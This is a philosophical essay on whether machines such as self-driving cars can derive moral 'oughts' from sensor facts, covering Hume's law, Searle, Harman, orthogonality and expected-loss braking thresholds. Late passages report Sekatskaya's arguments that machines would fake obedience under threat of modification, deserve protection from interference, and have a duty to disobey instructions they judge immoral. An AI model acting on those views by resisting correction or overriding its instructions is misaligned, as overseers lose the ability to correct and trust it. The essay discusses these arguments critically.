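The best reply is that children are born with a capacity for sympathy and disapproval as well as with senses, and Hume located morality in that capacity. The 2018 paper offers some support for this reply. Boyles adopts David Chalmers's distinction between artificial intelligence that extends or simulates human brains and artificial intelligence built in other ways, and accepts that the first kind would probably keep the basic values of its human sources. On this view, a brain contains values that no camera could supply. *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents* adds that people's sense of responsibility develops as their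 brains mature and as they come to understand and trust one another, while current machines have limited perception and few relationships.

This reply allows that the boy can make moral judgements, but it gives up the argument from sensing. If an inborn disposition can supply what his senses leave out, a reward function might do the same for a machine. The boy didn't choose his sympathy, which weakens the objection that it is his own while engineers imposed the machine's reward function. Natural selection, a process with no "ought" in it, produced his sympathy without having to derive it from facts. Simulated evolution, one of the methods that Boyles argues against, wouldn't have to derive its results either. Boyles can still insist, correctly, that having a disposition is different from being justified in following it, but this is as true of children as of machines.

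### Invalid, unjustified, or no judgement at all

Suppose the car brakes and its display shows "this car ought to brake". A critic might call the statement invalid, meaning that it doesn't follow from the information the car had. Boyles's argument does establish this for a car that has only sensor readings. But nobody builds such a car, and the criticism doesn't apply to a car that also has a braking rule.

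A critic might instead call the statement unjustified, but its invalidity alone would not show that. If the car has a value premise, we have to ask whether that premise is defensible. Boyles's doubts on this point apply to every ethical theory, so they count against a human driver's judgement as much as the car's.

The most radical complaint is that the car has not judged anything. Hume's law can't support this complaint, because a badly founded conclusion can still be a genuine judgement. A man who reads in his horoscope that Thursday is unlucky, and concludes that he ought to cancel his daughter's party, has made a real judgement on absurd grounds. Boyles moves between the complaint that a machine's judgements are badly grounded and the complaint that they aren't genuine. In the 2024 paper, Boyles asks whether bottom-up systems can make genuine moral judgements, and concludes that their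 judgements are "absent of good moral grounding, if not empty of any ethical value". Boyles presents this as a preliminary assessment, but the step from "badly grounded" to "not genuine" still needs an account of what judging is.

Other writers offer the beginnings of an argument that sensing machines cannot make moral judgements. *Moral zombies* restricts the language of moral decision-making to moral agents, and warns that calling a weapon "autonomous" or saying that it "chooses" a target suggests an agency the weapon may not have. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a distinction between moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A system might imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Boyles could use this distinction to say that a car which brakes because 2 is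 greater than 1 has performance without competence. That would be a respectable reason to deny that the car makes moral judgements, but it would not depend on Hume's law being true.

### Somebody else's values

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, doubts that armed machines are full ethical agents, but doesn't rely on Hume. Bellaby accepts that a machine can contain values and carry out ethically justified actions, but argues that the values belong to the people who programmed it. Bellaby distinguishes acting autonomously, or without supervision, from having autonomy, the capacity to reflect on one's own principles and reject them. A soldier can refuse an order, whereas a drone that learns remains an extension of its makers' will, even though it may find solutions they never thought of.

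This difference matters most after something has gone wrong. Bellaby imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips in front of it. The car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Somebody has to answer for the harm either way, and the car can't. Bellaby identifies who is responsible by asking who had a duty of care, who knew or should have known what might happen, and who helped to cause it. Several people can each be fully responsible, since one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If our car has a threshold of 5%, drives on at 2% and kills someone, this reasoning traces responsibility to the people who set the threshold, although none of them was on the road. Boyles's argument doesn't help to identify who is responsible, because nobody is at fault for a gap between facts and values.

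To have autonomy in Bellaby's sense, a machine would need to be able to question its basic principles, the standard it used to question them, the standard behind that, and so on without end. If designers fix any of these standards, they restrict the machine's autonomy, but if they fix none, the machine becomes unpredictable. A weapon, for example, might calculate that killing its owners would do the least harm overall.

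People don't meet this requirement either. We revise some of our convictions in light of others and never question all of them at once. Bellaby replies that being human gives us convictions to start from, whereas a machine has only what its makers put in. Bellaby adds that a machine's limits are part of the fabric of its being, unlike a soldier's conditioning. The reply is plausible for a 1% threshold in a car's code, which driving doesn't change, but less plausible for a system that acquired its standards in training and could lose them through more training.

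## Whether an observation can already contain a norm

If some facts already contained an "ought", Boyles's argument against sensing machines would fail, because nobody would need to add a value premise. Boyles thinks this is the only way around the argument for a learning machine with no moral theory programmed into it, and doubts that it works. The best candidates are reports of promises, nouns that name a job, words like "cruel" that both describe and judge, and observations of wrongdoing.

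### Jones's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, goes from a report of what a man said to a statement of what he ought to do:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised Smith five dollars.
3. Jones took on an obligation to pay Smith.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay Smith.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1 alone, since an actor on a stage could say the same words. Searle adds two premises. The first, about English, is that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise. The second is that those conditions hold. They require that Jones and Smith are both conscious, speak English and are in each other's presence, and that Jones is serious and is not drugged, hypnotised, joking or acting. All of this is ordinary empirical fact, although the list of conditions isn't exact.

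In Searle's view, line 3 follows from line 2 because promising is by definition placing oneself under an obligation, which makes it different from announcing an intention. The steps to lines 4 and 5 each need the proviso that other things are equal. Smith might release Jones from the debt, which would remove the obligation, or Jones might have a prior obligation that overrides it. Searle regards both steps as tautologies once the proviso is added. The "ought" in line 5 isn't instrumental, since Jones ought to pay whether or not he cares about Smith's good opinion.

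"Other things are equal" looks like a value judgement. Searle replies that it means only that nobody can in fact give a reason to the contrary, and often nobody can. If this reply fails, one can move the proviso into the conclusion, which is still an "ought": "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith". Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, reply to these last two steps, but the more damaging objection concerns the word "promise".

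An anthropologist who did not share our customs could repeat the same five lines but mean something weaker: Jones did what these people call promising, and according to them he ought to pay. Searle calls this version irrelevant, because the weaker argument doesn't show that the original is invalid. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, thinks this version is central. Words such as "infidel" and "apostate" also have factual conditions of use, but even when a person plainly meets them, most of us would use the words only with some sign that we reject the attitude that goes with them. We could treat "promise" the same way. That would be strange, but only because no tolerable society could do without promising.

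Flew also finds an ambiguity in "one ought to keep one's promises", which Searle says is as empty as "triangles have three sides". The derivation works only if "promise" has two meanings at once. On the first, something counts as a promise only if it creates an obligation. The sentence is then empty, but the facts about what Jones said don't establish that he promised, because we first have to accept that such words bind him. On the second, promising means saying the words under the listed conditions. The facts then do establish that he promised, but "he ought to keep it" is a substantial claim that somebody could deny.

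Russell's theorem can't settle this dispute. His models don't connect the word "promise" to the ideal worlds, so we can keep all the facts about Jones the same and choose ideal worlds in which he never pays. But the models would also permit a married bachelor, because they don't include the meanings of ordinary words, and Searle's case depends on what "promise" means. The ambiguity Flew points out is a better answer because it concerns that meaning.

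Suppose a household robot hears Jones make his promise. It can record line 1 with near certainty. For line 2 it has to estimate whether Jones was serious, which is harder but is the same sort of work as telling a person from a bin bag. It can then conclude, as the anthropologist does, that by the rules of English-speaking society Jones owes Smith five dollars. This is enough for a machine that reminds people of their debts. To conclude without reservation that Jones ought to pay, the robot has to apply the rule that people ought to keep their promises, and it didn't get that rule from what it heard.

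The proviso that other things are equal creates a further problem for the robot. If Smith wants the five dollars to buy poison for his wife, other things are not equal, but a robot without values could hear him state this plan and not treat it as a reason against paying. Searle can say that the proviso is false here regardless of what the robot concludes, but he concedes that checking it will often require evaluation. A machine that has only facts therefore can't tell when it may rely on the derivation. Under Searle's conditions for promising, the robot also couldn't make a promise of its own unless it were conscious.

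### Sea-captains, watches and pedestrian detectors

Arthur Prior, who devised the argument about tea-drinking, also pointed out that if a man is a sea-captain, he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre added the example of a watch. If it keeps terrible time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. We can't know what a watch is without knowing what it is for, so the concept of a watch already includes a standard for judging one.

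Machines have jobs too. The pedestrian detector in our car is a bad one if it misses half the pedestrians in broad daylight, and an engineer can say so without a moral theory. Could the car then get from facts about its own job to what it ought to do?

Prior's inference is valid but useless for this purpose. "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do" is true of a sea-captain under every choice of ideal worlds, including one on which sea-captains ought to scuttle their ships. So a captain can't use it to decide whether to go down with his ship.

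"This is a bad watch" has more content, but it is an evaluation, not an instruction. A landmine that fails to explode when a child treads on it is a bad landmine, but nobody ought to mend it. The "ought" that comes with a functional noun is only instrumental. MacIntyre went further and suggested that "human being" might also be a functional noun, as it was for Aristotle, so that people have a purpose whether they choose it or not. Even if that is true of people, a car gets its purpose from whoever ordered it.

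Functional nouns also don't settle how to trade off competing aims, which the car has to do. Suppose one detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand and brakes for fifty bin bags a year, while another misses two in a thousand and brakes for five bin bags. The meaning of "pedestrian detector" doesn't determine which is better, because it doesn't set how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian. Similarly, the meaning of "watch" doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a lighter watch.

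### "Cruel", "hazard", "civilian" and "surrendering"

To call a man cruel is to say roughly that he causes suffering and enjoys it or doesn't care, and also to condemn him. Philosophers call words like this "thick". Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue that facts and values are entangled. A historian can describe a king as cruel in an ordinary work of history, yet nobody would take the description as neutral.

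Flew's treatment of "infidel" suggests the main objection, that a word like "cruel" can be split into a description and a condemnation. Without the condemnation, "cruel" means only "causes suffering and doesn't care", and no "ought" follows from that. The philosopher John McDowell doubted that such words can always be split this way. Someone who couldn't see what is bad about cruelty might memorise the standard examples, but wouldn't know how to judge new cases, such as a practical joke or a strict diet for a fat dog. If McDowell is right, the cases of cruelty have nothing in common that one could pick out without caring about what makes them bad.

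Two tests help show whether a classifier's label already contains a norm. The first is whether people who agree about everything a camera could measure can still disagree about the label because their values differ. The second is whether someone can apply the label correctly while denying that it gives them any reason to act.

"Hazard" comes closest to "cruel". A hazard is something likely enough to do enough harm, and how much is enough is a matter of judgement. Two annotators who agree about the size, weight and position of a bin bag may label it differently because one of them cares more about motorcyclists. An engineer can replace the word with "object more than 20 centimetres high in the lane", which a camera can detect, but the engineer then makes the judgement by choosing 20 centimetres.

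"Civilian" is mostly a legal status, which covers roughly anyone who doesn't belong to the armed forces. Soldiers may recognize people as civilians and massacre them anyway. The duty to spare civilians comes from the laws of war, which a designer would have to add as rules. Values do affect borderline cases, since whether a farmer who fights at weekends counts as a civilian depends partly on whom we think it acceptable to attack.

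"Surrendering" works much like "promising". By convention, raised hands or a white flag count as surrender if the person is serious, and they put the enemy under a duty to stop shooting. A camera can detect hands above the shoulders, and software has to infer that the man is giving up and not reaching for a branch. But the word can be used in a detached way here too, since a commander who has ordered his men to take no prisoners can still recognise a surrender accurately. A machine that labels a surrender correctly therefore has only a fact about what a convention requires, as the household robot did after Jones spoke.

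A classifier outputs a score for each class. Someone must separately choose the score at which the software applies the label. If an engineer renames "surrendering" as "class 7", every score stays the same. So if a label contains a norm, as "hazard" probably does, the norm came from the people who labelled the training images.

McDowell's point still matters, because a classifier has to label cases that its annotators never saw. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that much of philosophy consists of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do this constantly. People start with intuitions about familiar cases, look for a principle that fits them, and then adjust the intuitions and the principle in light of each other. Sometimes this overturns a settled practice, as when someone decides that eating meat was wrong all along.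 Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become able to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. If ethics is specific to humans and not objectively correct, a machine that extended "cruel" in some alien way would not have missed any fact, but it would still have failed at the job people gave it.

### The burning cat and the cloud chamber

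If you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, accepts that this is an observation. All observation depends on concepts. To see children burning a cat, you must already know something about children, cats, petrol and fire, and seeing that it is wrong depends on the concept of wrongness in the same way.

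The difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a sealed vessel in which charged particles leave trails of vapour, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought is that a proton caused the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence of one. To explain your thought about the cat, we need the children, the petrol and your moral upbringing. We don't seem to need the further fact that the act is wrong, so your thought is evidence about you but apparently not about morality.

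Harman considers children who set fire to a cat because it is wrong. Even then, they act on their *belief* that it is wrong, and that belief would move them just as much if it were false. Harman also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports it indirectly. Nobody seems to need moral principles to explain an observation.

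A video classifier trained on clips labelled "wrong" and "not wrong" might label the burning cat "wrong". The pixels and the training labels would fully explain that output. If the annotators had approved of setting cats on fire, the classifier would have labelled the same pixels "not wrong". A proton classifier trained on bad labels would also make mistakes, but other instruments could expose them, for instance by measuring how far a magnet bends the particle's path. Harman's challenge is to name an instrument that could expose a mistake about the cat.

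Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a great deal. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of course notes, discusses Sturgeon's example of Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth was vain and indecisive, did not keep his commitments and did not care about the people he was meant to save. Sturgeon explains his conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also discusses the opposition to slavery that arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and French- and English-speaking North America. Slavery was ancient by then, but Sturgeon argues that its North American form was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps to explain the opposition.

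Sturgeon tests whether a moral fact is relevant by asking what would have happened without it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) applies this test to the cat and concludes that if the children had not been treating it wrongly, we would not have judged that they were. Their conduct would have had to be different not to be wrong. They might have been stroking the cat, for example, and nobody would have objected. So the wrongness does seem to make a difference to what we think.

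A defender of Harman can say that Woodworth's vanity and indifference are the whole explanation and that "bad" adds nothing to it. Sturgeon answers that Woodworth's badness consists in those traits, as water consists of H₂O. It would be odd to deny that water can put out a fire on the grounds that the H₂O does it. People discover such identities by investigation and may be wrong about them.

This answers Harman only if we already know which natural facts the moral facts consist in. A sect might believe that the wrong done to the cat is a waste of petrol. They could also say that if the act had not been wrong, no petrol would have been used and they would not have objected. Their explanation passes the test as well as ours does. Sturgeon grants that a false moral theory will produce false moral observations, but points out that a false scientific theory also produces false observations. That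 is fair, but it means that the test relies on the identity between wrongness and cruelty and can't be evidence for it. Pomona College's notes acknowledge that Sturgeon still has to explain how anyone discovers such identities.

Sinclair argues that we can't use moral explanations to decide what moral statements are. "Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was morally depraved" can work as a "programme explanation", which names a general feature whose presence ensures that a more specific cause is present. Even an expressivist, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes, can accept such explanations.

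### What a wrongness detector would detect

Sturgeon is a moral naturalist, which means he thinks moral facts are natural facts. "Natural" is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* considers defining natural facts as those people know scientifically, but notes that philosophers can't agree on which methods are scientific. An older edition mentions a proposal that natural facts are those with causal or explanatory power. This definition is more useful to an engineer, because a sensor can detect something only through its effects. If wrongness has effects, a machine could in principle detect it.

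The machine would not need a new kind of sensor. If the wrongness of burning the cat consists in gratuitous cruelty, the machine has to establish that the cat is suffering, that the children mean it to suffer or don't care, and that nothing justifies this. Cries and flinching are evidence of suffering, and the children's faces and words are evidence of their attitude. Justification is harder to observe. A vet also hurts cats, and seeing why that is acceptable requires weighing the pain against the cure. Similarly, the wrongness of driving on would consist in some combination of the 2%, the car's speed, the harm to a person and the danger from the traffic behind. The car can already estimate each of these, but combining them still requires a value premise.

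Many people feel that a detector of natural facts would miss the "ought" altogether. According to an essay in Boston Review, a dropped stone is under no obligation to fall, and nobody would blame it if it didn't. The naturalist can reply that the term "H₂O" doesn't suggest wetness either, though it refers to water. If wrongness is a natural property, then the detector detects wrongness, even if a description of its readings doesn't mention it. This is compatible with Hume's law for the same reason that supervenience is.

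Somebody would still have to calibrate the detector, and two of Harman's examples show why this is difficult. In an emergency room, a doctor can save one badly injured patient or five others, and it seems right to save the five. In another hospital, five patients each need an organ, and a healthy man in Room 306 has all the organs they need. The numbers are the same, but the doctor must not kill him for them. A detector built on the principle that fewer deaths are always better would give the same result for the emergency room as one built on the principle that one must never kill an innocent person, but a different result for Room 306. Most of us would say that the first detector is faulty, but we would be checking it against our own moral reactions.

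A naturalist could answer that the first makers of thermometers had a similar problem. They had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against, and had to start from what felt hot or cold. They made progress because instruments built from different materials could be made to agree, and because temperature helped to explain why things melt, boil and expand. Ethics might one day progress in a similar way. Until it does, a wrongness detector will only be as good as the moral theory its makers used to build it.

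### Machines that look for moral truth

Some people would rather let an intelligent machine find the right value premise than choose one themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has imagined a "normative realism bot" built on this plan. Its value system assumes that a platinum chest buried inside Mount Everest holds an envelope with a formula for ranking possible worlds. The robot predicts the results of its actions, guesses how the envelope would rank them and acts on its best guess. The envelope stands for moral facts as non-naturalists understand them, which are real but outside what science describes. On the usual version of this view, they also have no effects on the natural world.

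The robot may have strong feelings about what is written in the envelope. In one of Carlsmith's stories, its creator chose those feelings by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. She mentioned helium, so the robot woke up convinced that the world needs more helium. Once the robot learns this, it has no reason to trust the conviction, and thinking harder about helium won't help. Carlsmith argues that we would be in the same position if moral facts caused nothing, because evolution and upbringing would have shaped our moral feelings without being influenced by those facts. Harman's difficulty about the cat would then apply to all our moral beliefs.

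David Enoch, who believes in such facts, replies that our feelings could roughly match them because evolution made us value survival, and survival is at least somewhat good. Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying because the belief that survival is somewhat good is one of the beliefs in doubt, and the robot could defend its own conviction just as well by asserting that helium is somewhat good.

Suppose the robot learns that there is probably no envelope. It doesn't fall back on its own feelings, because nothing in its design makes it do so. It may go on digging, or act entirely on the small chance that the envelope exists. Carlsmith doubts that people are like this. Two friends who had stopped believing in non-natural moral facts would still free a deer they found caught in barbed wire. A designer whose machine has no value except "do what the moral facts require" is betting that such facts exist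 and that the machine can find them.

Even a machine that could find norms in its observations might not act on them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

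*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Unlike Hume's law, the thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom finds support in another of Hume's views, that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them. And even if everyone who fully grasped the moral facts would act on them, an excellent planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly.

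One could object that the thesis is plausible largely because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. Someone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence will say that the sand-counter isn't fully intelligent. Bostrom can give up the word "intelligent", because the sand-counter would be just as powerful whatever we called it. The thesis is weaker as a forecast, because the possibility of such minds doesn't establish how often any particular method of building machines would produce one.

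Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who all prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. If moral truths are objective in the way mathematical truths are, Sekatskaya sees a "decent chance" that rational machines would come to share our values without anyone forcing them to, an outcome called natural alignment. It is only a chance because nobody knows for sure what the moral truths are or how to discover them. Even without objective moral truths, Sekatskaya adds, any society of intelligent agents that need to cooperate might develop certain norms, such as a rule against killing its own members.

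Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can check it line by line until they find the mistake, but a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about the man in Room 306 have no such procedure. Two machines that started from different principles might not have one either.

An agent that knows what is right may also fail to do it. Sekatskaya says that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it, and that a free agent must be able to do wrong. But Sekatskaya also says that if moral realism is true, a machine that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values whatever its designers want. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the machine is free to do wrong, the truth of moral realism gives it a reason to behave well but doesn't guarantee that it will.

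A machine that could rewrite itself might keep its good values if it identified with them. Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now, and the machine might refuse to delete its values for the same reason. This account is plausible, but it applies only to a machine that already has good values.

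Sekatskaya thinks natural alignment would fail if people controlled machines by threatening to modify or delete them, because the machines would learn to fake obedience. People would therefore have to grant them rights, including protection from outside interference. A machine that found that its instructions contradicted the moral truth would also have a duty to disobey them. Suppose our car decided that a 1% threshold was immorally high and began to brake for every bin bag. The passengers would need a way to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or had a software fault.

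## How a stated goal turns facts into a choice

Most machines don't look for moral truths. Somebody gives them a goal, and they pick an action that serves it. In 1964 the philosopher Max Black argued that a goal can take us from facts to a "should", and gave an example from chess:

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
2. Moving the queen is the only way to do it.
3. Therefore, Fischer should move the queen.

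Black called the ban on such inferences "Hume's guillotine". Jedynak's Polish survey of the debate, *Artykuły o tresci etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (1967), reports that Black considers both premises factual and thinks anyone who accepts them but rejects the conclusion is probably joking or using the words differently.

### Is Fischer's wish a fact or a value?

The premise "Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik" can be read as a fact about Fischer's state of mind, which would be false if he were secretly playing for a draw. By Russell's test it is descriptive, since a change of ideals doesn't change what Fischer wants. But on this reading, the premises don't guarantee that he should move his queen. Suppose a gunman will shoot a hostage if Fischer wins. Fischer may still want to win, and the queen move still wins, but he shouldn't make it.

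Black could add "other things being equal". The Thomsons' reply to Searle, which Jedynak also summarises, helps to explain what this would achieve. If a ring looks like gold, weighs as much as gold, has a hallmark and came from a jeweller, we are entitled to call it gold until somebody gives us a reason not to. The evidence still doesn't entail that it is gold. Similarly, someone who has no reason to suspect a gunman is entitled to conclude that Fischer should move his queen.

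The other answer is that the wish is a disguised value premise. Hanfling (1997), in *'Is', 'Ought' and the Voluntaristic Fallacy*, associates this view with J. L. Mackie. On this view, the conclusion means "if Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, he should move his queen". The wish is in both the premises and the conclusion, so the argument adds no new "ought". Hanfling objects that people say "if he wants to" when they don't know whether he does, but someone who gives the whole argument does know and can drop the "if". The objection is right about the wording, but a "should" can depend on a goal even when nobody repeats the goal. If a tourist asks the way to the cathedral and you say "you should turn left", you haven't said that the cathedral is worth a visit.

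Both answers are right, because Fischer's wish is a fact for a spectator but a value premise for Fischer himself. The braking threshold is likewise a value premise for the car that applies it.

Black accepted that someone could grant the premises and still decline to advise Fischer, as Botvinnik's trainer surely would. Seeing that the conclusion follows is therefore different from acting on it. M. F. Cohen replied in 1965 that "should" sentences urge people to act and so are neither true nor false, which would prevent them from being conclusions of valid arguments. This goes too far because, as Finlay points out in *Oughts and Ends* (2009), one can judge, without approving of the murder, that a murderer who wants to escape detection ought to use poison.

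Even if Black's argument were valid, it might not refute Hume. In *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Stove objects that Black took Hume to mean that only facts follow from facts. On Stove's reading, Hume's thesis is only about ethical conclusions, so it doesn't cover advice about a chess queen.

### An "ought" that stays with its goal

Finlay analyses the instrumental "ought" in terms of probability. Suppose Max is trying to evade arrest. He could mingle with the crowd, which works 60% of the time, or slip out of the back door, which works 80% of the time. We treat the two options as equally likely beforehand so that Max's habits don't affect the answer. If we then learn only that he got away, the probability that he used the back door is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. For Finlay, "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to use the back door" means that, if Max evades arrest, he is more likely to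 have used the back door than any alternative. Because this definition contains no normative words, a machine with good forecasts could work out any number of instrumental "oughts" from facts alone.

However, these "oughts" do not settle what Max should do, because perhaps he is guilty and ought to give himself up. If wanting something made the means to it obligatory, people could create duties by having bad intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. It seems absurd to conclude that the ruler ought to kill him. Finlay answers that a conditional probability can't be separated from its condition. The 57% is a probability given that Max escapes, and the "ought" is tied to that goal in the same way.

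Another answer is that the ruler ought to either kill the rival, give up the intention to stay in power, or revise the belief that staying in power requires the killing. Philosophers call this a "wide-scope" requirement, because the "ought" covers the whole set of options. It doesn't tell the ruler to kill anyone, since giving up the intention would also satisfy it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises the case of someone who can't change either the intention or the belief, so that killing is the only way left to comply. A machine with a fixed goal is in this position whenever its forecasts are correct. Being able to drop the goal is what makes the wide-scope requirement tolerable, and the machine's designers can do that but the machine can't.

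Finlay's definition also covers only one goal at a time. The surest way for Max to evade arrest may be to shoot himself, which he presumably doesn't want to do. Finlay suggests that when people weigh several goals at once, they are asking which action has the best expected value. Our car has to compare actions this way too, since it should avoid both hitting people and stopping dangerously.

### The cost of being wrong

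The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, with each loss weighted by its probability. For an action *a* and possible states *s*:

expected loss(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · loss(*a*, *s*)

Our car has two possible actions, braking and driving on, and two possible states, with a person there or not. We measure loss in units of one hard stop. Braking has a loss of 1 in both states, because the car stops in time and the jolt and the danger from behind are the same. Driving on has a loss of 0 if nobody is there and *L* if somebody is.

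| | Person ahead (probability *p*) | Nobody ahead (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | *L* | 0 | *pL* |

The car should brake when the expected loss from driving on, *pL*, is greater than 1. If *p* = 0.02 and *L* = 1000, the expected loss is 20, so the car brakes. If *L* = 20, the expected loss is 0.4, so the car drives on. The camera image, the state estimate and the forecasts are the same in both cases, and only *L*, which is how bad the designers consider it to run somebody over, is different.

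The choice still depends on the facts. If a lorry is so close behind that braking has an expected loss of 30, even the car with *L* = 1000 should drive on at a probability of 2%, because the expected loss from driving on is 0.02 × 1000 = 20.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule "brake when *p* exceeds 1/*L*". A threshold of 1% corresponds to *L* = 100, and a threshold of 5% to *L* = 20. For a car that minimises expected loss, setting the threshold at 5% is therefore equivalent to saying that hitting a person is only as bad as twenty hard stops. An engineer might be ashamed to write that statement but see nothing wrong with the threshold.

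Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, notes that such calculations use only the ratios between values. If we double every number in the table, the car behaves as before. Designers therefore don't have to price a life in pounds, but they do have to decide how many hard stops they would accept to prevent one collision with a person.

The rule "minimise expected loss" is a second value premise, and there are alternatives to it. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax. The worst outcome of braking has a loss of 1 and the worst outcome of driving on has a loss of *L*, so a car using minimax brakes whenever *L* is greater than 1, even if the chance that a person is there is one in a billion. Such a car would hardly move. Jeffrey objects that minimax treats nature as an opponent who knows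 what we fear and tries to bring it about. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when it is.

Minimising expected loss also doesn't make a choice a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coherence, the fit between an agent's actions and its aims and beliefs, from what the agent ought to do. A car that drives on because *L* is 20 is coherent, but so is a madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button that will start it. Philosophers who think that what people ought to do depends only on their desires would have to say that he ought to press it. Those who think that some things matter whatever anyone desires can say that he ought not to.

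Suppose the car brakes and the shape turns out to be a bin bag. The encyclopedia has a similar case, in which a woman wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bottle in front of her contains petrol. She ought to mix it with tonic given what she believes, but not given the facts. Expected loss determines what the car ought to do given its evidence. That evidence is all the car has to go on while there is still time to stop, so braking was correct even though it achieved nothing.

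### The threshold inside the detector

So far, the probability has come from the sensors and the loss from the designers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that the two are harder to separate than this suggests. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wonders what probability Manhattan Project scientists required, before the first atomic bomb test, for the hypothesis that the chain reaction wouldn't run out of control, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

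Statistical convention may not settle how much evidence is enough, though some people hope it will. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists the usual significance levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

The same decision arises in the car's detector if it has to report either "person" or "no person". If it reports "person" whenever a person is more likely than not, its threshold is 50%. By the rule *p* > 1/*L*, that threshold is right only if *L* = 2, meaning that running somebody over is as bad as two hard stops. The car would drive as if this were true even if the engineers thought the threshold neutral and nobody on the project held that view. At 2%, the detector would report "no person", and the planner, which receives only this report, would drive on even if its designers had set *L* at 1000.

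Jeffrey's remedy is to stop accepting hypotheses and report their probabilities instead. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The hypothesis "this batch is safe" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the laboratory simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, its verdict won't suit both the doctor and the vet. If it gives them the probability, each can weigh the risks of their own decision.

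It is good engineering for a car's detector to report the probability of a pedestrian, such as 2%, because the car uses the detector for more than one purpose. The car might dip its headlights at 0.1%, when a hard stop would be excessive. Reporting the probability lets each function have its own threshold. It also puts the value judgement in the planner, where someone can find it and argue about it.

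Rudner had already considered this remedy, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has made another value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considers this one of the strongest objections to his own view. It seems to apply more to the engineers than to the detector, which can output 0.02 without accepting anything. Before they sell the car, its makers have to accept that its probabilities are reliable, meaning that about two in every hundred shapes scored 0.02 really are people. They have to stop testing at some point, and when they ought to stop depends on how bad an error would be.

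Jeffrey's remedy has a more basic limit. The laboratory can report its probability and leave the decision to the doctor, but the car has to decide for itself, because it can't consult a passenger with one second left. Jeffrey's own example shows why it can't avoid deciding. If you bet on whether the ice on a lake will bear your weight, you can adjust the stake to your confidence, but if you skate on it, you can't limit how far you'll fall in if the ice breaks. The car can brake gently, but that is also a decision, and it may not stop the car in time. Somebody therefore has to choose *L*, or a threshold that implies it, before the car leaves the factory.

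### Who may choose the number?

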